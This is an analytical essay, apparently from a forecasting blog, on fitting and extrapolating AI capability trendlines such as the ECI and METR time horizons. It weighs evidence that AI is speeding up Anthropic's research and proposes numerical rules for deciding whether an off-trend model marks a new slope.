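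The record rose by 11.5 points in the 153 days from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2. The largest rise over a similar period in the fitted series was 8.7 points, in the 156 days from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. The recent gain is therefore unusual even for the steeper trend.

### What a miss at the edge of the interval is worth

If the trend continues and the interval is right, one new model in 20 will score above the interval's upper edge. About seven models set records each year, so if their misses were unrelated, there would be a 30% chance of at least one such score in a year. An occasional score above the interval is therefore unsurprising.

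Claude Fable 5.2's score is still some evidence that the pace changed. To measure how strong that evidence is, we compare how probable the score was under a steady trend and under a faster one. If the pace doubled right after Claude Fable 5, the line would give 173.8 for 9 November, almost exactly what Claude Fable 5.2 scored.

The strength of the evidence for the new trend over the old one is the ratio of the heights of their two bell curves at the observed score of 174. If the curves have the same width, and 174 is at the centre of the new trend's curve and at the upper edge of the old trend's 90% interval, the ratio is about four to one. Someone who gave a doubling of the pace a 20% chance beforehand, and a steady trend the other 80%, should now give each about a 50% chance. Comparing the chances of a score of 174 or higher, which are 1 in 2 under the new trend and 1 in 20 under the old,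 would overstate the evidence at ten to one, because it also counts scores of 180 or 190, which didn't happen.

The answer depends heavily on which interval is right.

| Basis for the width | Ratio in favour of a doubled pace | A prior of 20% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's interval | 4 | 50% |
| Standard interval plus error in the new score | 25 | 86% |
| Standard interval | 390 | 99% |

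The middle row assumes that Claude Fable 5.2's score is about as uncertain as Claude Fable 5's was in September. This assumption counts some of the error twice, because the scatter around the line already includes errors in the scores, but it leaves out the change of version. The middle row seems the most reasonable of the three.

All three ratios somewhat overstate the support for the faster trend, because a doubling is easy to choose after seeing the score. A forecaster who had chosen a 50% speed-up in advance would have predicted 170.9, and the ratio using Epoch AI's interval would then be less than three to one.

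GPT-6 Astra's score supports the same conclusion, but the two ratios can't simply be multiplied, because both models could be above the line for the same reason. The September line may have been slightly too flat, or the new version of the index may raise the top scores.

The same applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 as the top two models on the ECI. The line gives 168.2 for Astra's release date, and Epoch AI's interval runs from 164.6 to 174.3. Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2, so it too was around the upper edge. A second company reaching that level makes a fluke in one model's score less likely, but the two scores could still share an error.

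## Deciding what a model far off the line means

A model far off the line may be a lone outlier, the start of a level shift or the start of a new slope. Only later models' results can show which it is, so a forecaster should work out what each explanation predicts for those models before they are released.

### What each explanation predicts

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, but offered it only to selected partners for cybersecurity work. The line through Anthropic's earlier models rose 13.6 points a year on the AECI, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. The table gives the residuals from that line expected for comparable later models.

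| Explanation | 2 months later | 4 months later | 6 months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level shift | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Level shift, then twice the old pace | 8.1 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| New slope since Opus 4.6 | 11.6 | 17.4 | 23.2 |

The last row assumes that Opus 4.6 was on the trendline and that the whole gap opened steadily over the next two months. The pace over those months would then be about 48 points a year, three and a half times the old pace.

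If AECI scores scatter about as much as the public ECI's, by 1.2 points, the first comparable model is enough to tell an outlier from the rest. Telling a level shift from a new slope takes longer. The standard error of a slope, which is the typical size of its error, is

standard error = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where s is the residual standard deviation, t is each release date in years and t̄ is the average date. Suppose four evenly spaced models arrive over six months. The sum under the root is 0.139, so the standard error is 3.2 points a year.

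Four models are also too few to estimate their scatter well. Fitting a line leaves only two degrees of freedom, so the multiplier for a 90% interval is 2.92. A measured slope of 14 points a year then has an interval from about 5 to 23, which is from about two thirds slower to about two thirds faster.

Estimating the scatter from the thirteen older reasoning models gives eleven degrees of freedom, which lowers the multiplier to 1.80 and narrows the interval to between 8 and 20. This assumes that the new scores are as precise as the old ones, which is doubtful near the top of the scale. Waiting also helps, since seven models spread over a full year would give a standard error of 1.4.

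### How the slope ratio depends on the breakpoint

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, introduced the company's slope-ratio test. Anthropic calculates AECI scores from about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It keeps the best-scoring configuration of each of its own models and drops any model that doesn't beat its predecessors. It then fits a two-piece line and calculates the ratio of the two slopes.

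Anthropic tried a break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and found that the slope after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, because the line after the break covered only two months. Over two months, a one-point error in Mythos Preview's score changes the later slope by about 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4.

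Mythos Preview's score was also unusually uncertain. Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure the model well. It calculated error bars by recomputing the scores on random subsets of the benchmarks, and they were large. The company considered the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty. It also recalculated the scores using only the data available at each earlier release, to check whether every new model looks like a break from the trend when it first appears.

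Even with more models, dividing one slope by another combines the errors of both. The standard error of a slope ratio is roughly

R × √[(SE₁/b₁)² + (SE₂/b₂)²]

where R is the ratio, b₁ and b₂ are the early and late slopes, and SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors. An early slope of 14 ± 1 and a late slope of 28 ± 3.2 give a ratio of 2 with a standard error of 0.27.

A level shift can look like a speed-up in this test. Suppose scores jump once by 5.8 points and then continue at the old 13.6 points a year, with a new model every two months and no scatter. If the late line has to start where the early one ends, the slope ratio is 2.1 after six months, 1.6 after a year and 1.3 after two. So a ratio that drifts down towards 1 as models accumulate suggests a level shift, while one that holds steady or rises suggests a new slope.

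### Why Opus 4.7 did not settle it

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. According to its system card, Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line through the eight models up to Opus 4.6, within the normal range of error. This roughly matches the prediction in the table's outlier row, but Opus 4.7 was a poor test of that prediction.

Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so it did not count as a frontier model and Anthropic left it out of its slope ratio. Epoch AI's list of main numbered releases is also sensible, and it would naturally include Opus 4.7 and leave out Mythos Preview, which was a restricted preview. With that list, Anthropic's series would have shown no break in April 2026.

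The two models also probably differ in size. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times as large. If Anthropic had started a larger class of model, and each class was improving at the old pace, Mythos Preview would be well above the Opus line and the next Opus would be on it. In that case, we couldn't tell from Opus 4.7's score whether the next model of Mythos Preview's size would return to the old line.

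Opus 4.7 was also weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research. Staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview widely only since 24 February, so it could have helped with Opus 4.7 for at most seven weeks.

Opus 4.7 did show that the Opus models themselves had not sped up by April, and they had not clearly sped up by July either. At the pace of the models from Opus 4 to Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 would have scored about 160 on the public ECI in late July. It scored 161.6, a difference that ordinary scatter could explain.

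The slope of the old line is itself uncertain. The early slope, up to Opus 4.6, was 15.7 points a year in the Mythos Preview card and 13.6 in the Opus 4.7 card. Revised scores or a different way of fitting the line could explain the change. Dividing a later slope by the lower figure gives a ratio about 15% higher.

### The estimates rise in the autumn

Anthropic's later estimates drew on more models. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 followed on 5 November. If Mythos Preview had been only a level shift, the estimated speed-up should have been falling by then. The rise is evidence against a pure level shift, but it is fairly weak because the three figures come from different sets of models and perhaps from different methods.

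For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models in the data, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic finished them after its staff had started using Mythos Preview, so they show whether Mythos Preview changed the pace of progress much better than Opus 4.7 does.

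METR placed the break in October 2025, which left a year of scores for estimating the late slope. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation under METR's main analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The confidence interval doesn't fully cover that uncertainty, and a ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

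METR's overall conclusion is therefore less precise than its calculation. Most of the project's staff think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

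One of METR's doubts is about the baseline, because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A low early slope raises the ratio just as a high late slope does. If the baseline was a fifth below Anthropic's normal pace, the ratio measured against that pace would be 1.5 instead of 1.9.

Another doubt is that the AECI may exaggerate progress on work that is hard to check, because it consists largely of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Naam offers some support for this from a different company, OpenAI, where the length of the real tasks that AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so this doesn't show that the AECI's slope is misleading. METR also says it might be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates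 had risen further very recently and the AECI has sometimes understated growth in AI's real-world effects.

The hardest doubt to resolve is about evidence that outsiders can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. According to METR, much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw it might not have agreed with the conclusion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and adds that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that redactions had affected them, so deliberate distortion is less of a worry than ordinary misjudgement, which outsiders have little chance of catching.

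In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions, saying that explaining the speed-up would help competitors copy it. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis will be most useful if it gives each model's AECI score, date and size class, so that others can fit a level shift and a new slope to the same data.

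### Catching up, a larger model or faster research

The possible causes also make different predictions, and some of these concern models other than the next one in the series.

| Cause | Anthropic's largest models | Its smaller models | Other companies' models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catching up | Rise faster until they reach the frontier | Much the same | No change |
| One larger model | Shift up once | No change | No change |
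| AI speeding up research | Keep pulling away from the old line | Also pull away, perhaps later | Also pull away if they use AI as heavily |

Catching up was a good explanation in April, when Anthropic was still behind the frontier on the public ECI. Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview on the public scale. The line through the thirteen reasoning models gives 159.5 for 7 April, so the estimate would put Mythos Preview close to the trend for the whole field. But the estimate comes only from converting Anthropic's own AECI scores, and Todd had heard that it was slightly too high.

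The autumn figures are harder to explain this way. Claude Fable 5 took the overall record in June, so Anthropic no longer had a gap to close on the public scale, although OpenAI took the record back in September. Bot Mutiny reports that including other developers' models lowers METR's slope ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would fit a slow baseline, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The acceleration could also be real but mostly confined to Anthropic. METR had unreleased models only from Anthropic, which makes the comparison with other companies less even.

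In May, Todd considered a fluke or an unusually large training run the most plausible explanations for Mythos Preview. A company can bring progress forward by training a much larger model, but it can't multiply the size by five every few months. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration over the whole period. Size could still have had an effect in April, since a company can spend its computing power on one large model instead of several smaller ones. But METR's conclusion makes size a poor explanation for a faster pace that lasted until October.

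A single step at Mythos Preview is also hard to reconcile with the later models, since even dprkay's fit with a jump had a steeper slope afterwards. I think it most likely that part of the rise in April was a one-time step and that the pace also increased over the following months. The evidence for the faster pace comes mainly from models that Anthropic has not released.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

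In April, Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the bend. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who had made those advances with little help from AI. Several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major discovery on its own turned out to be exaggerated, for instance because the model had carried out a human's plan.

Anthropic also pointed out that a model's score reflects the tools its developers had while building it. Mythos Preview could not have sped up its own development. Any effect it had should appear in models Anthropic developed later, so finding no AI speed-up in April does not rule out finding a large one in October.

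METR takes roughly this view. It thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, by October 2026. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

Whether that is plausible depends on how much a more productive staff speeds up overall progress. The effect is much less than one for one, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A simple assumption is that multiplying productivity by U multiplies progress by U^e, where e is below 1. When staff reported being about 4 times as productive with Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much. If we read this as a 40-fold gain in productivity, e is 0.19. Todd is more sceptical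 of the survey but expects real productivity gains to speed up progress more. He expects a 1.6-fold gain to speed it up 1.2 times, which makes e 0.39.

| Productivity gain | Overall pace if e = 0.19 | Overall pace if e = 0.39 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 12 times | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The bottom row uses the gain that staff reported in October for Anthropic's best internal model. If that figure is accurate, AI could easily explain most of the acceleration. But it comes from informal Slack polls. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

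Kwa (2026) gives a lower, less subjective estimate, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa calculates that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. A doubling would speed up progress by only 10% to 30%. METR's 80% would need about a fourfold gain in output if e is 0.39, or about a fifteenfold gain if e is 0.19. A fourfold gain by October seems quite possible, but a fifteenfold gain is much harder to believe, so METR's view of the cause is plausible mainly if Todd's estimate of the payoff is closer to the truth.

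The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to a doubling. In August the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

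If the interval for a slope ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8, the true value could be on either side of 2. A company that waits until the whole interval is above 2 will respond late, but if it responds as soon as the interval includes 2, it will often be responding to a doubling that hasn't happened. The company has to decide in advance how probable a doubling must be before it responds.

### A rule to write down before the next release

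Vague tests are easy to declare passed or failed after the fact. In May, Todd sensibly named some indicators to watch. One was whether Mythos Preview would reach a time horizon of six hours at an 80% success rate. It reached only about four, though that was still two doublings above Opus 4.6's one hour. Another was whether the next one or two big releases would be above the ECI trend. The next record-setter, Claude Fable 5, was almost exactly on the September line, and the one after it, GPT-6 Astra, was well above it, so the result depends on whether you count one release or two.

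A usable rule needs numbers. Here is one for the line through the thirteen reasoning models.

If a new record-setting model falls inside the 90% interval saved with the forecast, the forecaster keeps the line and adds the model at the next scheduled refit, with refits perhaps every six months. If the model falls outside the interval, the forecaster first repeats the comparison using scores from the same version of the index for all models. If the model is still outside, they keep the slope but widen the interval to cover both the old line and a parallel line through the new model.

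The forecaster then waits for four more comparable models, with at least six months between the first and the last. The model that prompted the test doesn't count among the four, because it was singled out for being far from the line and would bias the result. The forecaster has to define "comparable" in advance, for example as models that set a new overall record for the field, or as one company's models in a single size class.

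| The four later models | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Their slope is more than 6 points a year above the old slope | Replace the line with one that has a new slope |
| Their slope is not that steep, but they average more than 2 points above the old line | Move the line up and keep its slope |
| Neither | Keep the old line and treat the first model as an outlier |

The order of the tests matters because a new slope also raises the average residual and could be mistaken for a level shift. The thresholds are based on the standard errors, including the error in the old line. If nothing has changed, four models spread over six months have about a 5% chance of showing a slope more than 6 points above the old one. The rule almost always detects a doubling of the pace, but it detects a 50% speed-up only about 60% of the time. A forecaster who would lose more from missing a speed-up than from a false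 alarm should choose a lower threshold.

These rates depend on the scatter staying at 1.2 points. If the newest scores have a scatter of 2 points, the chance of a false alarm about the slope rises from 5% to 13%. The forecaster can bring it back to 5% by waiting longer, which is usually better than raising the threshold. The same thresholds with the signs reversed would detect a slowdown, but new records are also rarer during a slowdown, so the four models may take much longer to arrive.

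A list of record-setters needs one more rule, because an outlier can hide a return to the trend. After an outlier 6 points above the line, models that are back on the line can't set a record for about five months. If records came at random at the usual rate of about seven a year, there would be only a 5% chance of a gap that long, so the forecaster can treat five months without a new record as a return to the old line. Claude Fable 5.2 set its record on 9 November 2026, so on the public ECI those five months end in April 2027.

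## Extending one fitted line over several years

The hold-out tests covered predictions up to ten months ahead. Public arguments about trendlines are mostly about 2028 or 2030, and a forecast that far ahead depends much more on the slope than on whether the latest model scored a few points above or below the line.

### How small differences in slope compound

In METR's January 2026 revision, the doubling time is 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 88.6 days for models since 2024. Suppose we start from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, in November 2025. After t days at a doubling time of d days, the horizon is 320 × 2^(t/d) minutes. In hours, that gives:

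| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 196.5 days | 10 | 19 | 254 |
| 130.8 days | 14 | 37 | 1,770 |
| 88.6 days | 22 | 93 | 28,000 |

METR counts 167 working hours to a month, so the three-year figures are 1.5 months, 10.5 months and 14 years of human work. The fastest line is about twice as high as the slowest after six months and 110 times as high after three years.

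The uncertainty in a single fit also compounds. The 95% interval for the middle doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, so the three-year forecast ranges from 600 to 6,400 hours. Shortening the middle doubling time by a tenth, to 118 days, nearly doubles the forecast.

Error in the starting point stays the same factor however far we extend the line. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3. The uncertainty from the slope grows, and exceeds this after about 22 months. In a March note, METR (2026) warned that horizons were becoming more sensitive to the details of the analysis as models ran out of tasks they couldn't do. Fixing one mistake in the curve fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It changed older models' horizons less, so it also flattened the trend slightly.

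Forecasts of dates vary less than forecasts of levels. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon reaches one working month in February 2027 on the fastest line, September 2027 on the middle one and July 2028 on the slowest. That 17-month range sounds like much less disagreement than the 110-fold gap between the fastest and slowest lines at the end of 2028, though the same lines produce both. A forecaster should give both, because the dates alone don't show how far apart the forecast levels are.

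The ECI is already a kind of logarithmic scale, so a small difference in its slope can become a large difference in time horizon over several years. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's estimate. Over three years the difference comes to 7.2 points, which makes the time horizon 2.7 times as long if five points still correspond to one doubling.

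### What the usual interval leaves out

The line through the thirteen reasoning models gives 204.5 for June 2029, three years after Claude Fable 5. The standard 90% interval is 4.8 points either way, or about four months of progress, which is too narrow for a forecast of AI three years ahead.

The formula accounts for scatter and for error in the line's height and slope, but it assumes the trend is straight. The two slight curves that fitted the same thirteen scores about as well as the line reach 191.3 and 176.9 at the end of 2027, both outside the standard interval of 180.7 to 187.5.

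A three-year interval from one fitted line also assumes that the trend won't break again. Frontier scores since late 2021 contain one or two breaks in about five years, depending on whether the flat year after GPT-4 was real. If breaks came at random at those rates, the chance of three years without one would be about 55% for one break or 30% for two. This estimate is very rough because it rests on one or two events, but a break within three years may well be more likely than not.

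More data of the same kind, such as another ten reasoning models, would narrow the standard interval but leave the chance that some new method changes the slope in 2028 much the same.

### When errors accumulate

Other technologies provide some evidence about how fast forecast errors grow. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They treated the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift and extended its latest value at the average past pace. The expected squared error of such a forecast, in units of K², is

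(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

where h is the number of steps ahead, m is the number of past steps used to estimate the pace, and K is the estimated standard deviation of the changes from one step to the next.

The h term comes from future surprises, which add up. The h²/m term comes from error in the estimated pace, which the forecast repeats at every step. The two terms are equal when h = m, so error in the pace becomes the larger one once a forecast extends further ahead than its data reach back. The fraction in front allows for error in K. The fraction is valid only if m is above 3, so a forecaster with two years of data has to count time in quarters or months.

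For two years of data and a three-year horizon, counted in quarters, m is 8 and h is 12, so h + h²/m is 12 + 18 = 30. Multiplying by 7/5 gives 42, and the square root of that is about 6.5, so the typical error is about 6.5 times K. The same calculation for one quarter ahead gives about 1.25 times K, so the three-year forecast is about five times as uncertain.

If we treat the gains between successive reasoning models as a random walk, K is about 2.3 points a quarter. For a 90% interval, we multiply K by √30 and then by 1.895, the value from Student's t-distribution with m − 1 = 7 degrees of freedom. The interval is 24 points either way, five times as wide as the standard one. The line predicts a rise of 43 points over three years, so the interval runs from 19 to 67.

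Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with hold-out tests on the historical data. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, each using the previous six years of data to predict up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because changes were correlated, so that one year of fast progress tended to follow another. Allowing for this correlation gave a good match.

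For AI scores, the correlation seems to be negative. In the reasoning series, a larger gain than expected was usually followed by a smaller one than expected, and the correlation between successive gains is −0.57. Scatter around a fixed line would produce a value near −0.5, and so would errors in the scores, because overrating one model makes the next gain look smaller. The 24-point interval is therefore probably too wide, though I trust it more than the 4.8-point one.

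There are reasons to be cautious about applying this result to AI. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that had shown no significant improvement over their full history, but a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones those would be. Their forecasts also improved with more years of history, up to the 16 they tested. AI forecasters can't easily use a longer history, because most older models belong to an earlier trend. On the other hand, several of the 53 remaining technologies had structural breaks, and the measured errors include their effects, so the breaks weren't large or frequent enough to make forecasting useless.

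### Forecasts we can already check

METR's first paper, in March 2025, reported a doubling time of about seven months. The strongest model on its chart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes in the revised scores. Doubling that every seven months gives the following forecasts.

| Model | Months later | Forecast | METR's estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
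| GPT-5 | 5 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 3.1 hours | 12 hours | 5–66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 13 | 3.8 hours | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 |

The last interval comes from Metavert. Every forecast is below the model's interval, and the last is at least two doublings too low. The intervals aren't independent, because the models were tested on mostly the same tasks, but the forecasts are clearly too low.

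The forecasts for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 failed clearly only after the scores were revised. With the original scores, the same method gives 95 minutes for GPT-5 and 136 for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimates at the time were 138 and 289 minutes, so both forecasts were low but within the intervals.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reports that METR's first paper had noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be only three to five months, but this estimate rested on six data points. The trend since 2024 turned out to predict later growth better than the longer trend did.

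One of the paper's main authors takes a kinder view in a January 2026 note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026). This author says the numbers that mattered most were the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, and the date when that trend reaches a one-month horizon, 2030, and thinks the paper did well on both. But the author also reports that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication, while a seven-month doubling time gives a factor of 2.4. The long-run slope can therefore describe 2019 to 2025 fairly well and still forecast 2026 poorly.

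Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) describes a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, judged inadequate well before the end of the year it covered. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that the pace had increased and raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

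In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra looked at the tasks themselves rather than taking that number literally. The model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that should take humans more than eight hours. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and the new guess was more than 100 hours.

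The original range was too narrow given what Cotra knew. If we read it as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it gave about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours, but a month later Cotra considered such a horizon likely. The range also didn't account for METR's revised scores, which were published two weeks after the forecast. With those scores, a 131-day doubling time starting from Claude Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of 45 hours at the end of 2026, which is above Cotra's 80th percentile even without further acceleration. The 89-day doubling time gives 124 hours.

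It is harder to tell whether the first forecast was wrong, because only five of METR's 228 tasks took humans 16 hours or more, too few to distinguish a time horizon of 24 hours from one of 100. Todd's converted estimate of 30 to 40 hours would be inside Cotra's original range and far below the revised guess, but it is itself an extrapolation. Forecasters should specify how they will judge the outcome if models exceed what the task set can measure.

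### Reasons to expect a slowdown

The most specific argument is Popst's, about reinforcement learning outgrowing the available computing power. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* adds dates to this argument, saying that horizons recently doubled about every three and a half months, and that growth will likely slow during 2026 and return to the seven-month doubling time in 2027.

Under this forecast, growth in horizons would slow, but horizons wouldn't fall back to the old line. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave them about ten times as long as two years at the old pace would. A forecaster who expects the slowdown should keep that gain in the projection and lower only the slope.

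So far the slowdown hasn't come. The two newest record-setters on the ECI, from September and November 2026, were both above the line. Those results count against the early part of the forecast, but they are weak evidence about 2027.

A second argument is about total computing power. The same post cites research by Whitfill and colleagues, who found that training compute had grown three- to fourfold a year and time horizons at a similar rate. Three more years of that growth would require 27 to 64 times as much compute. Cheaper chips would provide part of the increase, but the post argues that sustaining the growth after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. It also mentions Toby Ord's view that the recent gains came mainly from using more compute while models answer. In that case too, the pace should soon drop back, though Ryan Greenblatt has replied to Ord.

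Spending may also explain part of the latest acceleration. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reports that economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's speed-up to faster growth in spending and other inputs. This may conflict with METR's conclusion that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026, depending on what "much" means. If Imas and Garicano are right, anyone extending Anthropic's recent slope to 2029 is also predicting that its spending will keep growing at the recent rate.

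The third argument applies even if AI keeps getting better at research. OpenAI's September report on its own staff, *Research acceleration* (2026), points out that the tasks AI can't do take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. If AI makes four fifths of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the old time, so it is only about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the four fifths took no time at all, the job would be only five times as fast.

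Marcus objects that much of the recent progress came from giving models tools such as code interpreters and verifiers, not from scaling the models themselves, and that nobody has shown the curves will continue. Adding a tool might produce a gain only once. But developers have kept finding new sources of improvement, and someone who expected each one to be the last would have forecast too low every year since 2019.

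### Reasons to expect a speed-up

The main argument on this side is that better models help build their successors. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a pace 1.9 times the earlier one, is the strongest evidence that this has begun. OpenAI's evidence is more mixed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But the researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

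AI already does much of the implementation, while people still supply most of the ideas. A three-year forecast depends more on how long this division lasts than on the current slope. One of the researchers had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long.

Cotra argues that a team can divide a month-long software project into pieces and write down how they fit together, whereas a one-hour job like debugging one failing test can't usefully be split among several people. She suspects that many month-long projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks at most. If so, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of almost any length, with some agents managing and others carrying out the pieces. Time horizons would then rise sharply without the models learning much that was new.

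Cotra doesn't expect splitting up long projects to work completely. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. METR also requires each task in its set to be a coherent unit that can't be trivially split, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If most long projects split up well, METR would have few genuinely long tasks with which to measure a horizon of several months. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested using the calendar time a large team would need instead.

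METR also argues more generally, in its note on limitations, that an AI that could do anything a human can do would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential never reaches. If such an AI is possible, the doubling time has to shrink at some point. The next table again starts from Claude Opus 4.5, with a first doubling of 130.8 days, and changes the length of each later doubling by a fixed percentage.

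| Each doubling takes | After 1 year, hours | After 3 years, hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% less time than the last | 46 | 820,000 |
| 5% less | 41 | 8,100 |
| The same time | 37 | 1,770 |
| 5% more | 34 | 770 |
| 10% more | 32 | 440 |

After one year the five curves are still too close for current measurements to distinguish. After three years they range from less than three months of human work to about 400 years. In the top row, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into 1,308 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029.

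Fitting the existing data more carefully cannot show which row is right. The METR note makes this point about the AI Futures Project's model, where changing a similar parameter can move the arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

### From benchmark tasks to real work

Naam's comparison is the most direct attempt so far to measure how far benchmark horizons overstate what AI does at work. Naam compares time horizons converted from capability scores, at five ECI points per doubling, with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how often AI succeeds at tasks their staff give it. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the real horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The converted horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, and the horizon in the original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high.

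OpenAI's figures come from the sessions in which researchers used coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agent succeeded and estimated how long the task would have taken a human. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. In the September data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. An update in November, *Research acceleration* (2026), reported how often agents succeeded on their own:

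| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

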